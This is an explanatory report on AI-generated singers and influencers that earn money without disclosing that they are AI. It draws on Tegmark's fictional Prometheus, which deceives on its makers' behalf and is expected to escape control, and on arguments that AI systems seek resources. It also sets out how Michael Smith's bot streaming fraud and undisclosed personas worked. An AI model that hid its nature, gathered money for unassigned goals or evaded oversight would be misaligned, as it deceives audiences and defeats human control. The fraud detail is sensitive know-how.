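# AI systems that earn money and audiences through entertainment without disclosing that they are AI

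## What is the concern, and where does it come from?

Singers, fashion models, video hosts and radio presenters made with artificial intelligence (AI) now earn money on the same services as human entertainers, and many of them appear with no notice that they are AI-made. An *AI persona* is a public character whose face, voice or words come from an AI model. The *operator* is the person or company that sets up the persona and receives its income. *Disclosure* means telling the audience, in a statement or label, that a performer or a work is AI-generated.

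People often confuse two concerns. The first is that people use AI to make entertainment without disclosing it, which is common. The second is that an AI system might build an audience for itself, hide that it is an AI, and spend the money it earns on goals nobody gave it, which is much rarer. Even many examples of the first are not evidence of the second, so it helps to ask in each case whether a person or the AI system decided not to disclose.

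### The Omega Team

The fullest early statement of the idea is the fictional story that opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The magazine Nautilus also ran it as an excerpt, *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). In the story, the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, has built an AI called Prometheus that is unusually good at programming other AI systems. On a Friday morning, the team has Prometheus start redesigning itself. By nightfall it is capable enough for the next phase of the team's plan, making money.

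The team starts with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers transcribe recordings, label images and do other small jobs for pay. Prometheus can handle about half of the job categories, and it writes a small single-purpose program for each one. The team runs these programs on rented Amazon servers, behind thousands of accounts it opened months earlier in the names of fictitious people. Each dollar spent on server time earns more than two dollars in wages. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team immediately spends the money on more servers, so its funds double three times a day (roughly 9 percent an hour). It soon reaches a limit of about $1 million a day, beyond which it would use up the supply of tasks and attract attention.

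The Omegas decide that selling their own products would bring a higher return than trading shares. Computer games look most profitable on paper, since a hit might take $250 million in a week, but a security specialist on the team talks the others out of it. A game needs full access to the customer's hardware, and nobody can be sure what a complicated program written by Prometheus would do on a machine with an internet connection. A film doesn't carry this risk, because people can watch it and understand what they have been sent. The team therefore looks for something valuable, purely digital and easy for humans to inspect, and settles on a media company. It begins with animation to avoid awkward questions about who the actors are. Retellings of the story tend to leave out that the team chose entertainment partly for safety.

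Prometheus learns to make entertainment by watching a few hundred films and predicting their reviews. Meanwhile, the Omegas set up a media company with no public link to themselves. It claims to buy its shows from independent high-tech startups in places such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk, which few journalists will visit, but these suppliers are shell companies. They hire real people there only for marketing and administration, and these staff tell anyone who asks that the production team works elsewhere and is not giving interviews.

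The site opens with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of a series is free and the rest cost 49 cents. Within a month there are dozens of series, for toddlers through to adults, in all the major languages, with matching mouth movements and hand gestures. Revenue reaches $10 million a day in that first month and passes $100 million a day after three. By then Prometheus can generate actors indistinguishable from real ones, but the team holds back to avoid detection. People speculate anyway that a powerful AI is behind the company. The team responds with a disinformation campaign in which spokespeople in a Manhattan office elaborate on the cover story. As a front, the company also hires human screenwriters who have never heard of Prometheus.

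Within a year the company adds news channels, which are free, carry no ads and lose money by design. They are meant at first to win trust through good local reporting and real investigations. In politically divided countries the team runs a separate channel for each faction, under apparently separate owners. It starts trying to persuade viewers only about two years after launch. Documentaries soften old national quarrels, entertainment shows include sympathetic characters from the rival country, and online courses use what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next. Parties that adopt the team's slogans win elections, and an alliance of its companies gradually takes over the work of governments.

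In the prologue, a small group of people, the Omegas, do the hiding. They open the false accounts, invent the suppliers, hire the spokespeople and buy the advertising, which is one of the jobs they do not trust Prometheus with. Prometheus is kept in a room with no internet connection and sends messages and documents to a computer that the team controls. It takes part in the wrongdoing, including by advising on whom to bribe, but it deceives on the team's behalf.

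Tegmark did not expect that arrangement to last. In *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile review of the book, the critic Leonardo Impett notes that Tegmark insists Prometheus would escape control sooner or later. A later chapter retells the story with several endings, including that one. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Tegmark explains why the AI would want to escape by asking the reader to imagine being the last adult alive, locked in a cell by kindergartners who want help in making humanity flourish. Helping them by explaining everything through the bars would be frustratingly slow.

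Impett complains that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building such a machine. That is a fair criticism of the plot, which depends entirely on an AI going from below human level to far above it in a weekend. But the commercial half of the story doesn't require that jump. Ordinary operators can now buy tools that generate songs, faces and voices, and some of these operators have also used fake biographies.

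### How much is automated, how much is hidden

Tegmark's story combines two things that vary separately in real cases. One is how much of the work the AI does. At the low end, a person writes or performs and uses AI as a tool for part of the job. An AI persona with a human manager is further up the range. Models supply the persona's face, voice or words, while a person chooses what to publish and manages the accounts and deals. At the top, an *AI agent* is in charge. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a goal, and takes many steps without a person approving each one. An agent in charge would pick the material, publish it, answer the audience and handle the money.

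The other is how much the audience is kept from knowing, and here there are four steps:

- **Open.** The operator says plainly that the performer is AI.
- **Silent.** Nobody says anything, and the audience assumes what it likes.
- **False biography.** The operator gives the persona a human past, such as a home town or bandmates.
- **Denial when asked.** Someone puts the question directly and gets a false answer.

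Not disclosing that a performer is AI is hard to judge because it involves no false statement, and whether it misleads depends on what people expect. Cartoon viewers know the characters aren't real people. But people who see a photograph of a young woman on a beach are likely to assume she is real, and an operator who says nothing profits from that assumption.

Real cases fall at different points on both scales. Neuro-sama, an animated character created by a human developer known as Vedal, plays games and chats with viewers on the live-streaming site Twitch, and is openly AI. The channel's biography describes the software and programming languages behind the character, according to Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch's Most-Subscribed Channel* (2026). The band The Velvet Sundown belongs under false biography, going by The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga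 is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025). Its four named members do not exist, and its operators admitted on July 5, 2025 that the music was AI-generated. The radio stations that the startup Andon Labs handed over to AI agents are at the top of the automation scale, but are open about being run by AI. Between them they sold one $45 sponsorship, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*.

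The Omega Team reaches the last step of the concealment scale, denial when asked, but not the top of the automation scale, because people keep control of the accounts and the money. The case that worries AI safety researchers most would be at the top of both scales. The agent itself, rather than its operator, would also have chosen to hide, which neither scale measures.

### Where the money comes from

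The Omegas sold episodes from their own website. Real operators mostly earn through other companies' platforms, in four ways.

*Royalties* are the main income of a *synthetic musician*, an act whose recordings, and often its members and pictures, are AI-generated. Streaming services do not pay a fixed price per play. Spotify puts roughly two-thirds of its music revenue into a shared *royalty pool*, about four-fifths of it for recordings and the rest for songwriting, and divides the money by share of plays. An artist with 1 percent of a country's streams in a month brings in 1 percent of the recording royalties there. Every play of a synthetic act therefore slightly reduces what everyone else's plays are worth. The service pays the rights holder, who then pays the artist under whatever agreement they have. An operator who holds the rights to a band with no real members has no artist to pay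 and can keep the money.

An act can earn $1 million a year on Spotify even if 99 percent of listeners never hear it. Spotify (2026) reported payouts of more than $11 billion for 2025 and noted that 1 percent of the streams from 1 percent of listeners is enough to earn that much. The figures are consistent, since that share is one ten-thousandth of all streams, and one ten-thousandth of $11 billion is $1.1 million.

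*Advertising shares* work in a similar way for video. YouTube pays channels 55 percent of the net revenue from ads on their ordinary videos. For Shorts, its brief vertical clips, it allocates money from a common pool according to views, then pays each channel 45 percent of its allocation. The rates are the same whether a film crew or software made the video, so the profit in automation comes from lower production costs. An operator who can make a video for a few dollars can profit from an audience too small to cover a studio's costs.

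*Sponsorship* is a direct deal in which a brand pays to have its product shown or praised. It is the natural source of income for a *virtual influencer*, an AI persona or computer-drawn character with a social media following, whose operator can earn money from advertisers or subscribers. Advertisers spent $37 billion on online creators of all kinds in 2025 and were on course to spend $44 billion in 2026, according to figures from the advertising trade body IAB in Mobile Marketing Reads' *Creator spend hits $37B*. Tegmark's fictional Omega Team, at $100 million a day, would earn about $36.5 billion a year, which is nearly the 2025 total for all those creators and far more than any real case on record.

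*Subscriptions and gifts* come straight from fans. YouTube gives creators 70 percent of net revenue from paid memberships and viewers' tips. Twitch viewers can buy subscriptions for themselves or each other, and can tip with a virtual currency called Bits. A run of such gifts sets off a Hype Train, and most of these end within minutes because viewers have to keep giving. Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026) describes Neuro-sama's record Hype Train, which lasted for hours. At the start of January 2026, the channel had over 162,000 active subscribers, the most on Twitch. The leading human streamer had around 74,000, according to TechRadar's *Twitch's most subscribed streamer is not human*. Some audiences will pay an AI entertainer even when they know it is an AI.

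All four kinds of income normally require an account in somebody's name and a way to receive payment. Three of them usually pass through a platform that takes a cut and can close the account. In the story, the Omegas avoided that dependence by owning the website. Few real operators can do this, so platforms have power over most of them.

### Why an audience is a resource

The argument that an AI system might seek any of this for itself is older than Tegmark's book. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including a drive to acquire resources, unless their builders explicitly counteract them. He reasoned that more resources usually help with a goal, whatever it is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess-playing robot that has no interest in wealth but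 will try to steal matter, energy and time, unless it is designed very carefully, because they would let it play more chess. The relevant resources for present-day systems are more mundane, so *resource acquisition* here means an AI system gaining money, computing power, accounts or human help that it can use for further ends.

Philosophers dispute how strong the tendency to acquire resources is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do. Gallow found some built-in biases, such as towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but concluded that we should not consider such an agent more likely than not to gather resources. One can object that models this abstract contain little that resembles opening a bank account. The dispute matters less for entertainment,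 though, because the agents' goals are not chosen at random. Andon Labs, for example, told its radio agents to find sponsors. When an agent is instructed to earn money, it is supposed to acquire resources, and the open questions are whether it keeps to the permitted ways of doing so and what happens to the money afterwards.

An audience is a resource, as money is, and in some ways a better one, because a dollar can be spent only once while the same followers can repeatedly bring in ad revenue, sponsorships and gifts. YouTube also requires a new channel to build an audience before it gets any share of advertising money. Under rules that take effect on February 1, 2027, the channel will need 8,000 hours of qualified viewing in a year or 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days.

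Advertisers who pay creators are partly buying their relationship with an audience. Marketing Dive reported that in an IAB survey of more than 450 people who decide on advertising budgets, 48 percent called creators essential to their plans. Respondents gave creators' connection with their audiences as one reason for spending there. Psychologists call the viewer's side of this connection a *parasocial relationship*, in which someone feels they know a performer who has never heard of them. This bond makes a performer's recommendation of a face cream worth paying for, and it can extend to recommendations of anything else.

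The Omega Team clearly valued its viewers more than its revenue. It spent part of the fortune from its entertainment channels on news channels that could never make money, and it waited about a year before using the news channels to persuade anyone.

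## How do undisclosed synthetic musicians make money?

The operator of a synthetic musician earns royalties from plays, which can come from real listeners or from software that imitates them. The best-known acts attracted real listeners, but the largest sum a US court has dealt with came from plays by software.

### What one act's plays cost the others

The recording and songwriting parts of a royalty pool reach their owners by different routes, according to *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, a US Department of Justice indictment for streaming fraud. Owners of recordings get their share through record labels or distributors, which deliver tracks to the services. Songwriters and publishers get theirs through collecting organizations. Someone who generates a song and owns all the rights in it can collect both shares.

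Suppose a service has $600,000 to divide for a month in which people play 200 million tracks. Each play earns 0.3 cents. A new synthetic act then gets 1 million plays. If people play it instead of other music, the total stays at 200 million and the act takes $3,000 that would have gone to others. If they play it on top of their usual listening, the total rises to 201 million and each play earns slightly less. The act gets $2,985, and everyone else combined gets $2,985 less. A singer with 2 million plays then receives $5,970 instead of $6,000.

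If a streaming service divides a royalty pool R in proportion to plays, a new act with p plays receives R × p / (P + p), where P is the total number of plays for all other acts. This money reduces what the other acts receive, unless the new act attracts new subscribers whose fees enlarge the pool.

A human newcomer with a million plays would cost the singer the same $30. But synthetic acts are cheap to make in bulk, and twenty of them, each with a million extra plays, would cut the singer's $6,000 to about $5,455.

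### Acts with real listeners

The Velvet Sundown released its first album, *Floating on Echoes*, on June 5, 2025, and its second, *Dust and Silence*, on June 20. Its Spotify biography listed four invented members and their roles, with Gabe Farrow as the singer. Other Spotify users included the songs in their playlists, one of which collected music from the Vietnam War era, where soft 1970s-style rock did not stand out. Someone who puts on a playlist like that hasn't chosen the band and has little reason to look it up. By the end of June, the band had several hundred thousand monthly listeners.

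Reporters then began asking whether the band existed. A man calling himself Andrew Frelon, who ran an account in the band's name on the social network X, called the suspicion baseless. He then told *Rolling Stone* that the project was an art hoax and had used Suno, a program that generates songs from written descriptions. He soon admitted that he had nothing to do with the band and had made up his role to fool journalists. The actual operators admitted on July 5, in a new Spotify biography, that the band was a synthetic project under human direction. At about that time, the band passed a million monthly listeners.

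The flat denials therefore came from an impostor. The operators only had to supply a false biography and then keep quiet for a month.

The band's million monthly listeners probably didn't bring in a lot of money. Royalties depend on plays, and somebody who heard one song on a playlist counts as a listener. If each listener played five songs in a month, at 0.3 cents a play, the band would have earned about $15,000 that month before any distributor's fee. The five-song figure is a guess, since the operators have published no royalty statement. That income would be poor for a real four-piece band paying for a studio and a manager, but very good for one or two people paying for a subscription to a song generator.

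Breaking Rust, a synthetic country singer, reached number one on *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025 with "Walk My Walk". The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a few thousand sales were enough to top it. The royalties from those sales would have been small, but the chart position brought far more publicity than the sales alone could have. The song's credits name a writer, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, about whom very little is public. This is closer to withholding information than to inventing a band history, as The Velvet Sundown did.

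Xania Monet, a synthetic rhythm-and-blues singer, is publicly known to be the work of Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi. Jones has explained on television that she writes the words and uses Suno to turn them into songs. In September 2025 she signed a record deal with Hallwood Media, reportedly worth up to $3 million. Monet's songs also reached *Billboard*'s charts, including one for radio play. A label offering such a deal is paying for expected future income and for a person who can keep writing, so an operator in hiding would find it hard to get one. Streaming royalties don't depend on whether the operator is known, so a play of Xania Monet earns the same as a play of The Velvet Sundown.

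Chart compilers have begun to treat synthetic acts differently. An act kept off a chart loses publicity but not royalties. In January 2026 the Swedish branch of IFPI, the recording industry's trade body, kept "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") off the country's official chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The song, released under the name Jacub, had been the most-played in Sweden on Spotify. Its makers replied that AI was one tool in a process that people controlled. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that *Billboard* uses the French streaming service's detection software to identify AI-generated songs on its charts. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), reported for Deezer, found that 60 percent of streaming users want fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts.

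### When the listeners are fake too

Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties without an audience. He relied on *artificial streams*, which are plays that bots or paid listeners produce to earn royalties or climb charts. His bots were simple programs that played songs continuously.

Smith bought email addresses in bulk, many in the names of fictitious people, and used them to open accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. As many as 10,000 accounts were active at a time. Opening them was tedious, so Smith paid people abroad and in the United States to type in the details. "Make up names and addresses," Smith wrote to one of them in May 2017, adding that everyone should be over 18. Most of the accounts were on family plans, which cost less per person. Smith paid with debit cards from a company that supplies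 cards to businesses for their staff, after telling the company that the invented people were employees. The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, using software to hide that they all belonged to one household.

The best-known arithmetic in the case is Smith's own. On October 20, 2017, Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the business, which prosecutors later quoted:

- 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts each made 1,040 bots.
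- Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in all.
- At half a cent a play, that came to $3,307.20 a day, $99,216 a month and $1,207,128 a year.

A bot that plays 636 songs a day has to start a new one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds, day and night. On these figures, each account would have earned about $95 a month, far more than a place on a family plan costs. This profit is possible because subscribers pay a flat fee, while the service pays acts according to their share of all plays. If the service instead divided each subscriber's fee only among the acts that subscriber had played, a bot could never earn more than its own subscription fee.

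Smith made this estimate a year before the first AI-generated songs, when the bots were playing his own recordings and a music publicist's catalogue. A shortage of songs limited the scheme. If 661,440 daily plays are spread over 100 songs, each song gets more than 6,600, which looks suspicious for an unknown song played by a few accounts. With 10,000 songs, each gets about 66.

On March 6, 2018, one of the distributors told Smith that a song fitted the pattern "usually linked to store end streaming abuse". Smith replied that "we have no intentions of committing streaming fraud" and asked the company to release it anyway. In October 2018 the same distributor had reports of abuse from several streaming services and planned to remove all of Smith's releases, which he called "absolutely wrong and crazy". That same month Smith wrote to two partners that they needed "a TON of content with small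 amounts of Streams", and the bots began playing AI-generated music.

One of Smith's partners ran an AI music company. In February 2019, the company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month, with Smith owning all the rights. In return, it got $2,000 a month or 15 percent of the streaming revenue, whichever was more. At the minimum fee, each song cost between 20 cents and $2. The partner wrote that the songs were "instant music" rather than "music". The files were named with strings of letters and numbers, so Smith generated song titles and artist names for them, including Calm Baseball, Calorie Event and Camel Edible.

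By June 2019 Smith was reporting 88 million plays in total and about $110,000 a month. In one month of 2023 the bots made 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, four times the 2017 estimate. In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play, less than the half cent in the 2017 email.

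Smith used a large number of AI-generated songs to keep the plays per song low, and the plays didn't require human listeners. Prosecutors wrote that a billion plays across tens of thousands of songs would mean only a couple of plays each. The correct figure is more than 10,000, but they were right that a large catalog spreads the plays thinly. Smith had hundreds of thousands of songs. If 4 billion plays were spread evenly over 200,000 of them for five years, each song would get about 330 plays a month on four services combined.

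Smith's concealment was unusually thorough, but it was mostly aimed at the companies that paid him. In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that distributes online royalties to US songwriters, stopped his payments and asked about fraud. His representatives answered that none of the works were computer-generated and that "Mike is the 'human' author!" On the earlier scale, this was denial when asked. Authorship probably affected the money directly, because US copyright law protects only what a human has created. People did all the deceiving. Smith modified the playback software, chose the false names and signed the agreements, while the AI produced cheap material.

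Smith's scheme still resembled the fictional Omega Team's in that he put earnings back into fake accounts, spending $1.3 million in royalties on the debit cards between about 2020 and 2023. But the Omega Team did work its customers wanted, whereas there was no demand for music by Smith's acts, such as Calorie Event.

Smith pleaded guilty on March 19, 2026, to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison For Super Intelligence-Assisted*, 2026). The Music Network reported that the charge carried a maximum of five years in prison and that Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. That is less than the $10 million or more alleged in the indictment and the $12 million Smith had boasted of. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months on October 6, 2026. Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years (Cooke, *Music industry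 welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith's conviction was the first for streaming fraud in the United States, though Denmark had already had one.

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist or songwriter, which prosecutors and music industry groups disputed. The money did come out of other musicians' share of the royalty pool, but very few of them could have noticed the difference in their statements, because $8 million over seven years is less than a tenth of 1 percent of what Spotify alone paid out for 2025. No single victim had much reason to complain, which may help explain why five years passed between the first distributor's warning and the MLC's decision to stop paying.

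### How much synthetic music there is, and who plays it

Deezer has published more about AI-generated music than most services. Its software scans audio for traces that song generators leave, usually too faint for people to hear. Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals* put Deezer's first count, in January 2025, at about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *75000 AI generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* put it at nearly 75,000, or 44 percent of all new tracks. The counts in between come from Music Business Worldwide's *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and two company releases, Deezer (2025) for September and Deezer (2025) for November. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

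| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

The figures are rounded, so the last column is approximate and the dip in September may not be real. Still, uploads of other music seem to have stayed at around 90,000 a day, while AI-generated tracks have nearly doubled the total.

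The growth may have slowed since June. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was still giving a figure of nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, with AI tracks passing half of uploads only on peak days. But Deezer's running totals imply a rate well above any daily figure it has announced. It counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million by the end of August 2026, which leaves over 28 million for eight months, or about 118,000 a day. Perhaps the software has also been finding AI-generated tracks among older uploads.

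Very few people play this music on Deezer. Fully AI-generated tracks get between 1 and 3 percent of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all plays, though the share could be higher because 85 percent is a maximum. Earlier figures in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* give a similar result. AI-generated tracks got 0.5 percent of plays, and up to 70 percent of those were fraudulent, so genuine plays made up at least 0.15 percent of the total.

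That fraction of a percent of the $11 billion that Spotify paid out for 2025 would be between about $16 million and $50 million, split among a very large number of tracks. This is only an illustration, because Spotify's listeners may play more or less AI-generated music than Deezer's.

Deezer concludes that the main purpose of uploading these tracks is fraud. That goes a little beyond its data, which measure plays, not uploaders. A few people with large bot networks, like Smith, could produce most of the fake plays while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. AI-generated tracks also account for a minority of the fraud on Deezer. In 2025, 8 percent of all plays were fraudulent. Fake plays of AI-generated tracks made up at most 0.85 to 2.55 percent of all plays, which is between a tenth and a third of the fraud. The other fake plays went to other music, which Smith's bots also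 played before he had AI songs.

Deezer's low listening figures for AI-generated music partly reflect its own policies. It leaves AI-generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so a synthetic band can't easily reach listeners there the way The Velvet Sundown did on Spotify. It also refuses to pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent. The share of genuine listening could be much larger on a service that recommends AI-generated music like any other.

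One hint of this comes from Deezer, where nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, Wendel reported. Deezer describes these new users as coming from other streaming services. But someone with hundreds of saved songs could easily have one such track, and people who switch services may not be typical listeners. The figure suggests that AI-generated music has reached most of these people, but it doesn't show how often they play it.

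Detector errors are probably a smaller problem. Deezer says its software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At current volumes, that would mean at most about nine human-made tracks wrongly flagged a day. Deezer sells the software to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting high accuracy and in encouraging alarm about AI-generated music. The count also leaves out songs that are only partly AI-generated.

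Comparable numbers from bigger services are hard to find. The law firm Venable (2026) cites another platform that removed over 75 million spam tracks in twelve months, but that figure isn't comparable with Deezer's count because spam includes human-made uploads. Deezer's count also doesn't separate acts that disclose their use of AI from those that don't. Its software analyzes a track's sound, so a song by Xania Monet, whose creator has explained on television how she makes the music, would count the same as one by a fictional band that hides its use of AI.

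## Who runs AI influencers, and what do they earn?

A virtual influencer has to post almost every day and look like the same person each time. This takes far less work than it used to, but still more than running a synthetic band, which may need only a few pictures and a paragraph of biography. The operators include marketing agencies, a venture capitalist running an experiment and a medical student in India. Most published earnings figures come from the operators themselves.

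### How an operator makes and runs a persona

Operators start by writing a character, as Rijo explains in *Explaining AI influencer* (2026). The character has a name, an age, a city, a subject such as fitness or fashion, and a past that makes the account read like somebody's life. Early operators built the figure in 3D modelling software. Most now fine-tune an image or video model on reference pictures so that the face stays the same across hundreds of posts. Another program generates the voice, and a language model may draft the captions and replies to private messages.

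In *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real*, Moore (2026), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes in unusual detail how she created a persona named Janie. Every August, students at the University of Alabama post videos of themselves trying to join its sororities (women's social clubs), and a large audience follows along on TikTok. In 2026, Olivia Moore presented Janie as one of these students to see how people would react. She took a photograph of an Alabama dormitory room from the internet and asked ChatGPT to put a shy student in it. The first result was a conventionally beautiful blonde. Moore wanted someone who would stand out, so she kept asking until she had a redhead with big glasses. Every later video started from that image.

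ChatGPT also helped write the instructions for the video models. Minimax 3, a Chinese model, made the clips of Janie talking, and xAI's Grok Imagine 1.5 made the clips of her dancing. Moore didn't use Seedance 2.5, the best model for humanlike video, partly because of its price and partly because it is TikTok's own model, so TikTok was more likely to flag its videos. *A Fake Sorority Hopeful Took Over RushTok* (Burba, 2026) reports that Moore made three or four takes of each video, kept the best, and spent $10 to $20 a day. The week's videos cost about $100 in total and took about half an hour a day to make. They got more than a million views, at a cost of about a hundredth of a cent each.

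Moore still made most of the decisions. When a commenter marvelled at how clear a video was, she lowered the resolution of the next one so that it would look more like it was filmed on a teenager's phone. When viewers objected after every sorority dropped Janie, Moore wrote an apology that got Janie back in. Moore also left off the AI label that TikTok's terms require.

Other operators run AI influencers in bulk. *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* describes Doublespeed, a start-up that lets customers aim posts at particular cities. Its staff first use each TikTok account a little so that it won't look new or automated. Doublespeed's co-founder said it had raised $1 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Moore's firm.

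### From free posts to paying customers

Janie never sold anything, but commercial operators can charge brands for posts or earn a commission when a follower buys through an affiliate link. Many instead send followers to a subscription site, often Fanvue, an OnlyFans competitor that allows AI-generated pornography.

The hard part is getting followers, and one shortcut is to post fake pictures with celebrities. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* looked at six personas with about a million Instagram followers between them. One, @ayannasoblack, got over 3.2 million likes for fake pictures of its character in a gym with the actor John Cena. Five of the six had a Fanvue page, where people could pay for explicit pictures and presumably to chat. Most didn't say on Instagram that they were AI. About two weeks later, Indicator's *The Instagram AI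 influencer grift is evolving* added ten more accounts, with nearly 3 million followers, that used the same method. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* found personas posting fake pictures of themselves in bed with LeBron James or with Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

An older method was to take a real woman's video and put the persona's face on it. How-to guides repeatedly recommended this in 2024, according to 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies*. The result is hard to spot because only the face is fake. Some "AI" influencers therefore owed their most convincing material to women who had never agreed to take part and presumably got none of the money.

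### Five personas and what they told followers

| Persona | Followers | What the profile said | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lil Miquela | Millions | Nothing, for two years | Her makers staged a reveal in April 2018 |
| Aitana López | 391,000 | "Virtual soul", with a link to her agency | The agency is open about it |
| Emily Hart | Thousands within weeks | A conservative American nurse | Her operator talked to *WIRED* in 2026 |
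| Bindi Raye | Over 80,000 | A 20-year-old fly-in, fly-out worker | ABC investigated in September 2026 |
| Janie | 1,300 | A 19-year-old student | Viewers worked it out in about three days |

People often cite Lil Miquela as the honest kind of virtual influencer, but she didn't start that way. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou launched the computer-drawn character on Instagram in April 2016 without explanation. Two years later a storyline about a hacked account revealed that she was the product of Brud, their Los Angeles start-up. Disclosure did not scare advertisers off, since her Calvin Klein advert with the model Bella Hadid appeared in May 2019, a year after the reveal. (It did lead to an apology.)

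Aitana López, an AI influencer presented as a pink-haired fitness enthusiast, belongs to The Clueless, a Barcelona agency. Its founder, Rubén Cruz, has said the agency made her because it was tired of depending on human influencers with egos. Her profile calls her a "virtual soul", which is a vague way to disclose that she is AI, and someone scrolling past a photograph may never open the profile. Cruz told an interviewer in 2023 that a Latin American actor with about 5 million followers had asked her out, and Kandangwa (2026) repeats the story in *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media*. Cruz didn't name the actor, and the story is good publicity for the agency.

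Bindi Raye is a much clearer case of a false biography. She was presented as a fly-in, fly-out worker, someone who travels to a remote Australian site for a set number of days and then flies home. Her posts included opinions about the food at work, a favourite sports team and friends to drink wine with, and her account linked to Fanvue. LADbible's *Truth behind viral influencer dubbed 'every guy's dream girl'* (2026) summarizes how ABC, the Australian broadcaster, identified her as AI-generated. Lettering in the background was gibberish, and her face and high-visibility jacket changed between posts. The jacket sometimes carried the logo of a real mining company, which told ABC it had never employed her.

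Instagram began removing the posts for failing to make clear that they were AI-generated. Earlier that month, Lacsina (2026) had reported in *Instagram cracks down on AI influencers pretending to be real people* that Instagram might also stop recommending undisclosed AI profiles. After being exposed, the account posted new pictures with a caption advising people not to believe everything they hear, which is close to a denial. Some commenters asked to see the operator's real face, but many others kept complimenting the AI-generated one.

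According to Moore, about 30 percent of the comments on Janie's first video already called her AI. By the second day, people on Reddit were comparing the number of drawers in her dresser between videos, and by about the third day there was a consensus that she was AI. Who had made her, and why, went undetected for longer. Moore's account contradicts the Spanish outlet Qué!, which reported in a headline that she had gained her 1,300 followers without anyone noticing (Qué!'s *La influencer falsa de inteligencia artificial que sumó 1.300 seguidores en TikTok* (2026)).

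TikTok did worse than the audience at recognising the videos as AI-generated, labelling eight of 20. Its first warning to Moore was about not switching on the "paid partnership" setting after she made up a sponsor for one of Janie's outfits as a joke.

The eight labels had no visible effect on views or comments. This is weak evidence that labels don't hurt operators, because most regular viewers knew by then that Janie was AI. Approval of the account fell sharply when viewers found out, then recovered as Moore began adding hints and jokes to the story. When Moore finally appeared on camera to explain herself, people who had followed the story were mostly friendly, but comments became much more negative once the video reached people who hadn't.

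### Brands that invent customers

Some AI personas don't need followers. On June 21, 2026, *The Guardian* reported that brands were using AI-generated people in videos that pass for real customers' experiences, such as wedding testimonials and unboxings, without telling viewers. PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) relays the findings and notes that no British rule required companies to disclose this. The people who make the videos work under non-disclosure agreements, according to *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database.

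In this trade, the brand commissions the persona, pays for the video and chooses not to disclose that it is AI. The face can be new each time, so suspicious viewers don't have a long-running account to search, as they did with Janie. A contract that states a fee would be much better evidence of income than an interview, but the agreements don't leave the makers free to talk about the work.

### What the income figures are worth

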